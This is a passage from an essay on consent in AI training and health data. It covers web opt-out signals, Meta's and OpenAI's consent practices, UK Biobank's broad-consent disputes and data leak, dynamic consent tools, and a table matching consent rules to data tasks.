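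These lists somewhat exaggerate the role of defaults. Lawenda took them from Common Crawl, a public web archive that doesn't contain sites that block its crawler. In a random sample from Slovakia's register of domains, defaults accounted for only 30 per cent of refusals, while files written for a single site accounted for 47 per cent.

Under the definition of refusal as a person's expressed decision, a shopkeeper who never opened the settings page has not refused. Shoptet made the decision, and the shopkeeper left it in place. But a developer that ignores Shoptet's line for this reason can't treat sites with no signal as having agreed, because their owners haven't expressed a decision either. Lawenda's figures suggest that most of Shoptet's shopkeepers would also have left the opposite default in place.

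A developer should therefore honour the signal, whoever set it. It can't easily tell which shopkeepers chose the setting, and the text of a few thousand shops would add little to a general model. The platform bears more responsibility. Some shopkeepers may want AI assistants to know their products, so a platform that decides for them should tell them or, better, ask them when they open the shop. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has asked new customers whether to allow AI crawlers.

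Even a deliberate signal comes from whoever runs the site. Hutiri and colleagues note that rightholders often can't change the robots.txt file of a site that carries their work, and the people a page describes have even less say. If Mara's station allows AI crawlers, they can collect her broadcasts whether or not she agrees, and she has no robots.txt file of her own to refuse them with.

### Meta's forms and Sora's defaults

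Companies that collect data from their own users could easily ask for their consent. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has trained AI on the public posts of adult users in the EU since May 2025. It relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis and offers these users a form to object. *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object* (Cole, 2026) describes users who gave a reason and got an email approving their objection. Cole, whose account is American, tried the form through connections in London and Belgium and got an error page saying the form was "only available to people in certain regions". Americans don't see the option. In a 2024 notice to Europeans, Meta also warned that it might still process information about objectors who appear in other people's photos.

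In October 2026 Meta changed its terms for business accounts so that it could train its products on content from websites connected to those accounts. After a backlash, it moved the start date from 30 October to 20 November, removed the word "train" and limited the use to advertising and business products. The new wording still lets Meta use the content to "develop" those products. Many owners learned of the change only from journalists. A shopkeeper who kept using Instagram would have accepted the terms without reading them, which is even weaker evidence of consent than ignoring a letter.

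When OpenAI released its video generator Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, the "cameo" feature could put a living person's face in a video only if that person had opted in, but copyrighted characters could appear unless their owners opted out. Within days the app was full of cartoon characters in scenes their owners would not have approved. On 3 October Sam Altman promised rightholders control closer to the opt-in rule for faces. Users could also generate dead celebrities. After insulting videos of Martin Luther King Jr. appeared, OpenAI blocked his likeness at his estate's request and let representatives of recently deceased figures opt out.

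Altman announced the change three days after Sora's release, so it is hard to believe that opt-in for characters would have been impractical from the start. The change applied only to what Sora would generate, and it gave people whose films had helped train the model no way to remove them.

### What honouring refusals costs a model

In 2025 Dongyang Fan and colleagues tested a claim developers often make, that respecting every opt-out would make models much worse. They trained language models with 1.5 billion weights on two versions of the same web text, one complete and one without the sites that blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025. The models did about equally well on tests of general knowledge, but those trained without the blocked sites did worse in specialised fields such as biomedicine, where a few large publishers hold much of the best text.

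Swiss universities applied the same filter at full scale for Apertus, an open language model with up to 70 billion weights that they released in September 2025. They also applied it retroactively. If a site blocked AI crawlers in January 2025, they removed its pages even from archives that were years older. The filter removed about 8 per cent of the English text and 4 per cent of the text in other languages. Apertus performed about as well as other models whose makers had published their training data.

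Honouring refusals could weaken models more as more owners refuse, because refusals are concentrated among the sources with the best text. Lawenda cites a 2024 audit in which 26.5 per cent of the 2,000 largest sources in AI training collections had restrictive rules, compared with 3.4 per cent of sources chosen at random. But in the experiments the loss fell mainly in a few specialised fields, where a developer can identify the publishers and negotiate with them. An opt-in rule for the whole web would remove far more text, though the Comma models, trained on openly licensed text, show that a developer could still build a useful model.

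### Asking when someone types a prompt

Hutiri and colleagues at Sony AI, the research arm of the electronics and music company, propose checking permission each time someone uses a model. They think this is a better time to ask than before training, and that people debating training data overlook it. Consent to training is permanent and covers every later use, so an artist must either accept all of those uses or give up every benefit.

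The system would use one program to pick out any particular artist, song or voice in a prompt, and a second to look these up in a registry, where rightholders record what they allow and can change or revoke it. The registry would treat unlisted artists as having refused, so nobody could request them. For example, suppose a user asks for "Rolling in the Deep" in the voice of the singer Grimes. Grimes allows people to use her voice with their own songs but not with other people's, so the system would decline and suggest that the user upload something original. When it approved a request, it would record the use so that the artist could be paid.

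This suits voices well, because the harm usually comes from the output, and a singer may welcome a fan's song but reject an advert. It would have spared OpenAI its reversal over Sora 2's characters. But nobody has yet shown that such a system works, and the proposal lists difficulties. Users may find wording that gets past the check. A song can have a dozen rightholders who disagree, and somebody has to run the registry and settle disputes between countries. Famous artists would probably earn most of the money, because users ask for people they have heard of.

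The larger gap is that a prompt need not name anyone. A request for "a warm, low-voiced morning presenter" names no one in the registry, but if the model has learned from Mara's broadcasts, the answer may sound like her. The proposal classes such requests as generic and admits that it can't obtain consent for them. It also does nothing for artists who reject AI altogether, since the model has already learned from their work by the time anyone types a prompt. Hutiri and colleagues accept that permission for training still matters, and it is the only permission that helps someone who objects to the product itself, as Mara might.

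## Broad, tiered and dynamic consent

Even when someone says yes, it isn't clear how much the yes covers or how long it lasts. Opt-in and opt-out rules don't settle either question, because they only determine how to treat people who never answered. UK Biobank is opt-in, enrolling only people who sign up, but a single signature covers decades of research that nobody had planned when the person signed.

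Suppose a hospital would like to reuse a patient's chest scans. It could word its request in five ways:

- *Specific consent* covers one study: "Dr Osei's team may use my scan from March to test software that looks for lung cancer."
- *Broad consent* covers a range of studies that a governing body will choose: "Researchers may use my scans for any health research that the hospital's ethics committee approves."
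- *Tiered consent* divides future uses into categories: "Cancer research: yes or no. Heart research: yes or no. Research by companies: yes or no."
- *Meta-consent* lets the patient choose how the hospital will ask her: "For university research: ask me each time, count me in, or count me out. For company research: the same three choices."
- *Dynamic consent* reaches her through an app or website: "A new study would like to use your scans. Yes or no? You can change your answer at any time."

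A patient could also give *blanket consent* to any future use, with no limits and nobody to enforce them.

These labels overlap in practice. In *Enabling Demonstrated Consent for Biobanking with Blockchain and Generative AI* (2024), Barnes, Aboy and colleagues treat dynamic consent as a way for a biobank to offer any of the other consent models. In *Dynamic consent* (2024), Bruns and Winkler use the term only for asking donors about every study, and most of their objections apply only to that practice.

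Tiered consent forms become outdated because their categories blur as research changes. A patient who ticked "cancer research" in 2015 had no box that covered a medical chatbot that a company trains on cancer notes and sells to answer questions about anything.

### Agreeing to a system of governance

Defenders of broad consent accept that a donor can't know about studies nobody has designed, but they don't think she needs to. She can know what the biobank is for, who will choose the studies, which kinds of study they may not approve and how she can leave, and she can agree to that arrangement. Similarly, someone who pays into a pension fund lets its managers buy shares she has never heard of, within limits she could read.

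Critics reply that consent can't be informed when neither the biobank nor the donor knows what the donor is consenting to. Bruns and Winkler answer that this amounts to complaining that broad consent is broad. They add that if the critics were right, a biobank would have to turn down broad consent even from donors who prefer it. They cite a survey of German cancer patients in which most preferred broad consent and study-specific consent was the least accepted model.

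This support seems to be conditional. For *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts*, van Gils-Schmidt, Hinrichsen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 members and representatives of German patient organisations. Most favoured reusing health data, but they disliked the lack of information, the missing research aim and how long a broad consent lasts. One wanted no money in return, only to know which projects used the data. The members came from organisations that run their own patient registries, so they were probably more open to data sharing than most patients.

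Bruns and Winkler seem right that a donor can be informed about an arrangement without being informed about each study. But the arrangement has to match its description. A saver who joined a green energy fund has a complaint if the managers buy coal, and she has little protection if they have also dismissed the independent auditor. UK Biobank has faced both kinds of complaint, about uses that didn't match the description and about the loss of independent oversight.

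### What UK Biobank's volunteers agreed to

UK Biobank recruited its volunteers between 2006 and 2010. Its stated purpose is to support research "intended to improve the prevention, diagnosis and treatment of illness" and to promote health throughout society. Volunteers let it use their records and samples for "health-related research purposes", even after they died or became incapacitated, and it promised to ask them again about anything their consent didn't cover.

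Barn (2025) argues in *Consent and its discontents* that UK Biobank volunteers' consent may never have been valid and that, even if it was, some approved uses went beyond it. A leaflet told volunteers that the researchers might include commercial companies "looking for new treatments". Few readers would have thought of consumer DNA-testing companies such as 23andMe, which later used the data.

The sharpest dispute is about insurers. UK Biobank promised in the leaflet that insurance companies would not receive any individual's information or test results. It meant identifiable information, and it has let insurance firms train risk-prediction algorithms on de-identified records. It argues that volunteers consented to approved health research by all kinds of companies, and that measuring disease risk more accurately serves the public. Barn replies that insurers want these measurements to set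 premiums, and that people with unlucky genes may pay more or be unable to get cover.

If public evidence sets the scope of consent, as Dougherty holds, it is doubtful at best that participants' consent covered the insurers' research. An ordinary reader told that companies may look for treatments, and that insurers will not get anyone's results, would conclude that insurers would not be using the data. UK Biobank could have prevented this misunderstanding with one more sentence, and it had reason to, because people had specifically raised insurance research when it consulted the public on its rules.

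Barn's other main example is embryo screening. In 2015 UK Biobank gave a researcher data for work on the genetics of height, body mass and cognitive ability. The researcher and colleagues later used data from almost the whole cohort to train an algorithm that predicts traits from DNA. The researcher also co-founded Genomic Prediction, an American company that tests embryos for people having IVF. Genomic Prediction now screens only for disease risk. Another American company, Heliospect Genomics, which got access to UK Biobank data in 2023, has claimed its method can produce a gain of more than six IQ points in a child.

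Heliospect needed UK Biobank's approval to get the data, so UK Biobank could have turned it down or asked the volunteers. It had less control over the uses of published research. Once a finding about genes and test scores is in a journal, anyone can apply it to embryos, and a consent form can't prevent that without giving every volunteer a veto over its use.

How well broad consent protects people depends on who checks the way their data is used. An independent council used to monitor whether research fitted UK Biobank's purpose, though critics called it toothless. UK Biobank has replaced it with an ethics committee of its own board, and people involved in the project have described access to the data as "relatively permissive".

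Legislators can take some of these decisions away from committees. The European Health Data Space, a new EU framework for sharing health records, will require researchers to get a permit from a public body and work inside secure computer systems. It bans using the data for advertising or for sorting people by insurance risk. Patients may opt out, but Grech and Pace (2026) point out in *The European Health Data Space and biobanking in Europe* that nobody has settled how these opt-outs fit with the consent donors gave to biobanks. If a volunteer signed a biobank's form in 2010 and later opts out of the new system, it isn't clear which decision should count.

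### Volunteers' records for sale

On 20 April 2026 UK Biobank told the British government that sellers were advertising its data on a Chinese website owned by Alibaba. *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons* (Murray, 2026) described three listings, at least one of which appeared to cover all 500,000 volunteers. According to *A message to our participants*, by UK Biobank's chief executive, Collins, the records came from researchers at three academic institutions, whose contracts required them to keep the data secure. UK Biobank suspended those institutions, then closed its research platform to everyone while it limited the size of the files researchers could take out. In October Collins announced that an outside security firm had approved the platform, but in mid-November researchers were still waiting for the authorities to let it reopen (Caixin, *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查*,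 2026).

Ministers and UK Biobank stressed that the data contained no names or addresses. They couldn't say exactly what it did contain, Murray told MPs, because Alibaba had removed the listings (Parallel Parliament, *UK Biobank Data*, 2026). According to Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach*, it could have included sex, month and year of birth, socioeconomic status, lifestyle habits and measurements from samples. The campaign group medConfidential objected in *The latest Biobank Screwup (April 2026)* (2026) that removing names protects people only from strangers.

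Arithmetic supports medConfidential's claim. The volunteers were 40 to 69 when they joined, so they were born in roughly 400 months. Birth month and sex together give 800 combinations, each shared by about 600 people. Dividing each group into ten bands of socioeconomic status would leave about 60. A colleague who knows these details about a volunteer, and also knows that the volunteer smokes and has had a hip replaced, may be able to narrow the 60 to a single record.

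Murray also reassured Parliament that the volunteers had explicitly opted in, knowing that researchers around the world would use their data. But they had agreed only to use by approved researchers working under a contract, and that consent didn't cover a researcher copying the data for use outside those terms.

Asking volunteers about each study would not have prevented the sale. The danger came from sharing the whole collection with thousands of scientists, which someone deciding whether to join an asthma study would probably not consider. This favours asking people about the arrangement as a whole, provided they are told when it fails and someone keeps overseeing the researchers. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, similarly argues for oversight that continues after researchers receive access.

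### Dynamic consent in practice

The longest-running example of dynamic consent is the Cooperative Health Research in South Tyrol (CHRIS) study in northern Italy, which has used it since 2011. More than 13,000 adults from one Alpine valley joined in the first round, and they can change their choices over the years on a website. In a 2022 account of the first decade, Deborah Mascalzoni and colleagues, who work on the study, reported high participation.

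The figure is encouraging, but CHRIS had no comparison group using ordinary consent forms, so the result can't be attributed to dynamic consent. People in one valley may also join because they know the staff or because their neighbours have joined. The volunteers agree to health research in general instead of approving every project, so CHRIS is closer to broad consent with an online account than to the model Bruns and Winkler criticise.

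Australian Genomics, a national research programme, built a similar web application called CTRL, which Matilda Haas and colleagues described in 2021. Patients can record who may use their samples and data in future research, choose which results to receive, and follow their progress through the study. The team designed CTRL around international data-sharing standards, so that a patient's choice could in principle travel with her data. CTRL shows that such a tool is feasible. But people with a genetic condition have more reason than most to log in, so their experience is a poor guide to how an AI company's customers would behave.

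At a larger scale, repeated consent requests may tire volunteers. If a biobank approved 400 projects a year and a volunteer spent three minutes on each, she would spend 20 hours a year answering questions. If 1 per cent of the remaining volunteers stopped answering after each request, only 37 per cent would still be replying after 100 requests. Barnes and colleagues point to cookie banners, where repeated requests lead people to think less about each one. UK Biobank's volunteers already differ in how readily they answer its later surveys. On the web, few site owners ever change a default setting.

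Dynamic consent therefore leaves many more requests unanswered than a single form does, and the biobank needs an opt-in or opt-out rule for each of them. If silence counts as no, the dataset shrinks and skews towards the people with the most time and interest. If it counts as yes, most volunteers have in effect given broad consent.

People without internet access, or without the confidence to use a website, are left with whatever they chose first, as is anyone who loses mental capacity. This will affect many of UK Biobank's volunteers, who are now between their mid-fifties and late eighties. A telephone line and paper letters would help people who are only offline, but would add to the costs that digital consent was supposed to reduce.

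Barnes and colleagues, whose team includes people from AminoChain, a company in this field, propose "demonstrated consent" as a less tiring alternative. Donors give broad consent once. The biobank records every use of a sample on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to alter, and a chatbot explains the entries to any donor who asks. This would meet the wish of the German patients who wanted to know where their data went. But the ledger contains only the uses that somebody enters, so it would not have shown the listings in China.

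### Does more choice mean more autonomy?

Bruns and Winkler object to dynamic consent even if it works perfectly. They separate two arguments for it, one about information and one about control.

One objection to broad consent is that donors understand too little when they give it. Bruns and Winkler reply that a biobank can tell donors about every study without asking permission for each, since donors who dislike what they read can withdraw. This is a good reply for donors who only want to be informed. But withdrawal usually removes a person from all future research, so a volunteer who objects to one insurer's project has to stop helping cancer researchers too. England's national opt-out also doesn't let people refuse one project while allowing others.

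The argument about control is that donors should decide for themselves which studies to support. In response, Bruns and Winkler imagine a donor, Melvin, who accepts study A and rejects study B. He may have pressed the wrong button, acted on a whim, or preferred A because a man was leading it. They hold that respecting autonomy means respecting choices a person has thought about, whereas dynamic consent treats all of Melvin's possible reasons alike.

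Bruns and Winkler consider the reply that dynamic consent would also allow thoughtful choices. For example, a donor from a minority that has suffered genetic discrimination might want to limit research on her genes. They doubt that platforms would often offer such choices, because most studies on any one platform differ only in detail. They add that the neglect of women's health or rare diseases is a problem for research as a whole, which individual donors can't solve by steering their own data.

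Their case is strongest against the claim that dynamic consent makes donors equal partners in research, and weaker as a reason to ignore a donor's no. Doctors may not operate on a competent adult who refuses for a foolish reason, and Melvin's refusal seems to deserve the same treatment, even if he is a bigot. A biobank can respect his refusal without giving him an on-screen option for male researchers. The biobank decides which choices to offer, and it should include those that many people have good reason to want, such as excluding insurers. The UK Biobank disputes also show that studies using the same collection can differ in more than detail.

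Bruns and Winkler are right that a donor can't reform medicine through a consent screen, but many people who refuse only want to keep their own data out of a project they reject. Letting people choose which kinds of project may use their data serves that aim well.

### Consent to outputs nobody can foresee

Each of these models has a counterpart in AI. Specific consent suits a voice licence, such as a presenter agreeing to one assistant for two years. Tiered consent works if the categories follow what a model does to the person, such as learning from her, imitating her or making predictions about her, because these change more slowly than products do. Meta-consent suits someone with a large archive, who might accept every use in reading aids for blind people but want to hear about each advert.

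Broad consent is poorly suited to most companies because they have no independent body to decide which uses to allow. A customer who lets a company use her recordings "to train and improve our products" has given something close to blanket consent. European regulators accept broad consent for health research only within described areas and with extra safeguards, and commercial developers should have to meet at least that standard.

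*Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) gives three reasons to doubt that any of these forms of consent can work for generative AI. The first is the *scope problem*. An actor who records speech for audiobooks can't foresee every sentence that a model trained on the recordings might produce, including hate speech and political endorsements.

This is true, but consent rarely requires so much foresight. Someone who lends a friend a car doesn't know every journey the friend will make, but can still rule out trips abroad. The actor can likewise limit the licence to audiobooks, and a company that runs the model on its own computers can enforce that limit. The problem becomes severe when the company publishes the weights, because strangers who never agreed to the limit can then make the voice say anything. An actor who consents to publication therefore needs to understand that the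 company will no longer be able to enforce any limits.

Pistilli and Trevelin call their second reason the *temporality problem*. Traces of a person's data remain in the weights, developers keep modifying the model, and its outputs may become training data for other models. Each modification or reuse weakens the link between the original permission and what happens later. Pistilli and Trevelin suggest that some influence may remain even after retraining. If the model is retrained from scratch, that could happen only if the new training data include speech that an earlier model generated in her voice.

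Some health-law scholars want donors' permission for access to their future medical records to lapse after about five years unless they renew it. A voice licence could work the same way, with no reply counting as refusal. This would protect someone who has forgotten what she signed, but it wouldn't bring back copies that have already left the company.

Their third reason is the *autonomy trap*, in which people freely give consent that later reduces their freedom. Their examples include a borrower whose financial data help to train a system that later denies loans, and a person whose synthetic double acts against her values. The loan example is weaker than they suggest, because a system trained on other people's data could have denied the borrower a loan even if she had refused consent.

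The argument is much stronger for voices. Suppose Mara licenses hers for a modest fee, and her station then buys the synthetic version and cuts her hours. She has consented to a product that now competes with her and can be used at any hour. This doesn't make her consent invalid, since many ordinary contracts also restrict people's later options. But she should know about the risk beforehand, and a short licence with a veto over rival uses is worth more to her than a higher fee for an unlimited one.

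### What a choice can still change once the weights exist

Suppose Mara has licensed her voice and the developer gives her an app with four switches. If she turns off *advertising*, the developer can block adverts the same day, because it controls who uses the voice. If she turns off *sharing with partners*, no new company will get the model, but those that already have it will keep it unless their contracts say otherwise. Turning off *training* keeps her recordings out of the next training run but does not remove them from the current general model. If she turns off *the voice itself*, the developer can delete the fine-tuned weights.

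None of the four switches affects weights the developer has already published, so the app should show beside each switch what will change and from what date. Otherwise, she may agree to more because she believes she can undo it later.

Dynamic consent is most useful for recurring decisions, such as those about new products, partners and training runs. It adds little when a decision can't be reversed. In that case, the developer should ask one specific question and wait for a clear yes.

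### Matching the rule to the task

A developer needs one rule for people who don't respond and another for which uses a person's consent covers. In the table, opt-in and opt-out are the rules for people who don't respond, and broad and dynamic consent are two ways to decide which uses are covered. The best combination is different for collecting data than for selling a product.

| Task | Opt-in | Opt-out | Broad consent | Dynamic consent |
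|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Best for voices and identifiable health records, because a leak or an imitation can harm the person. Impractical for the whole web, because a developer can't reach every author. | Acceptable for public web pages if developers honour the signals. Acceptable for health records only in a secure public system whose patients know they can refuse. | Suits a research biobank, which stores data for studies nobody has designed. Unsuitable for a company without independent oversight. | Adds little at first, because one decision is enough, but it gives the developer a way to ask later. |
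| Training | Best for a model built mainly from one person, such as a synthetic voice, because leaving her out costs the developer little. | Acceptable for a general model in which each person's share is tiny, if the developer checks for new refusals before each run. | Works for a described kind of model, such as software that reads scans, if a committee approves each one. "AI training" alone is too vague. | Works until training starts. After that, a changed answer usually has to wait for the next run. |
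| Reuse of derived representations | Best for voice templates, named risk scores and fine-tuned weights, because they can affect the person much as the original data could. | Poor, because few people know that these things exist, so their silence means nothing. | Works only if the person knew that models and templates might be passed on, and if somebody checks each recipient. | A good fit, because new recipients keep appearing and the holder can ask about each. It fails once copies are out of the holder's control. |
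| Deployment | Best for products that speak as a person or predict sensitive facts about her, because these affect her directly. | Acceptable for predictions within a service she requested, such as a doctor's estimate of her risk, if somebody tells her about them. | Weak, because the possible outputs are so varied. A list of forbidden uses makes it safer. | The best fit for voices and likenesses, because the developer can change a setting within a day. Useless against weights that strangers have downloaded. |
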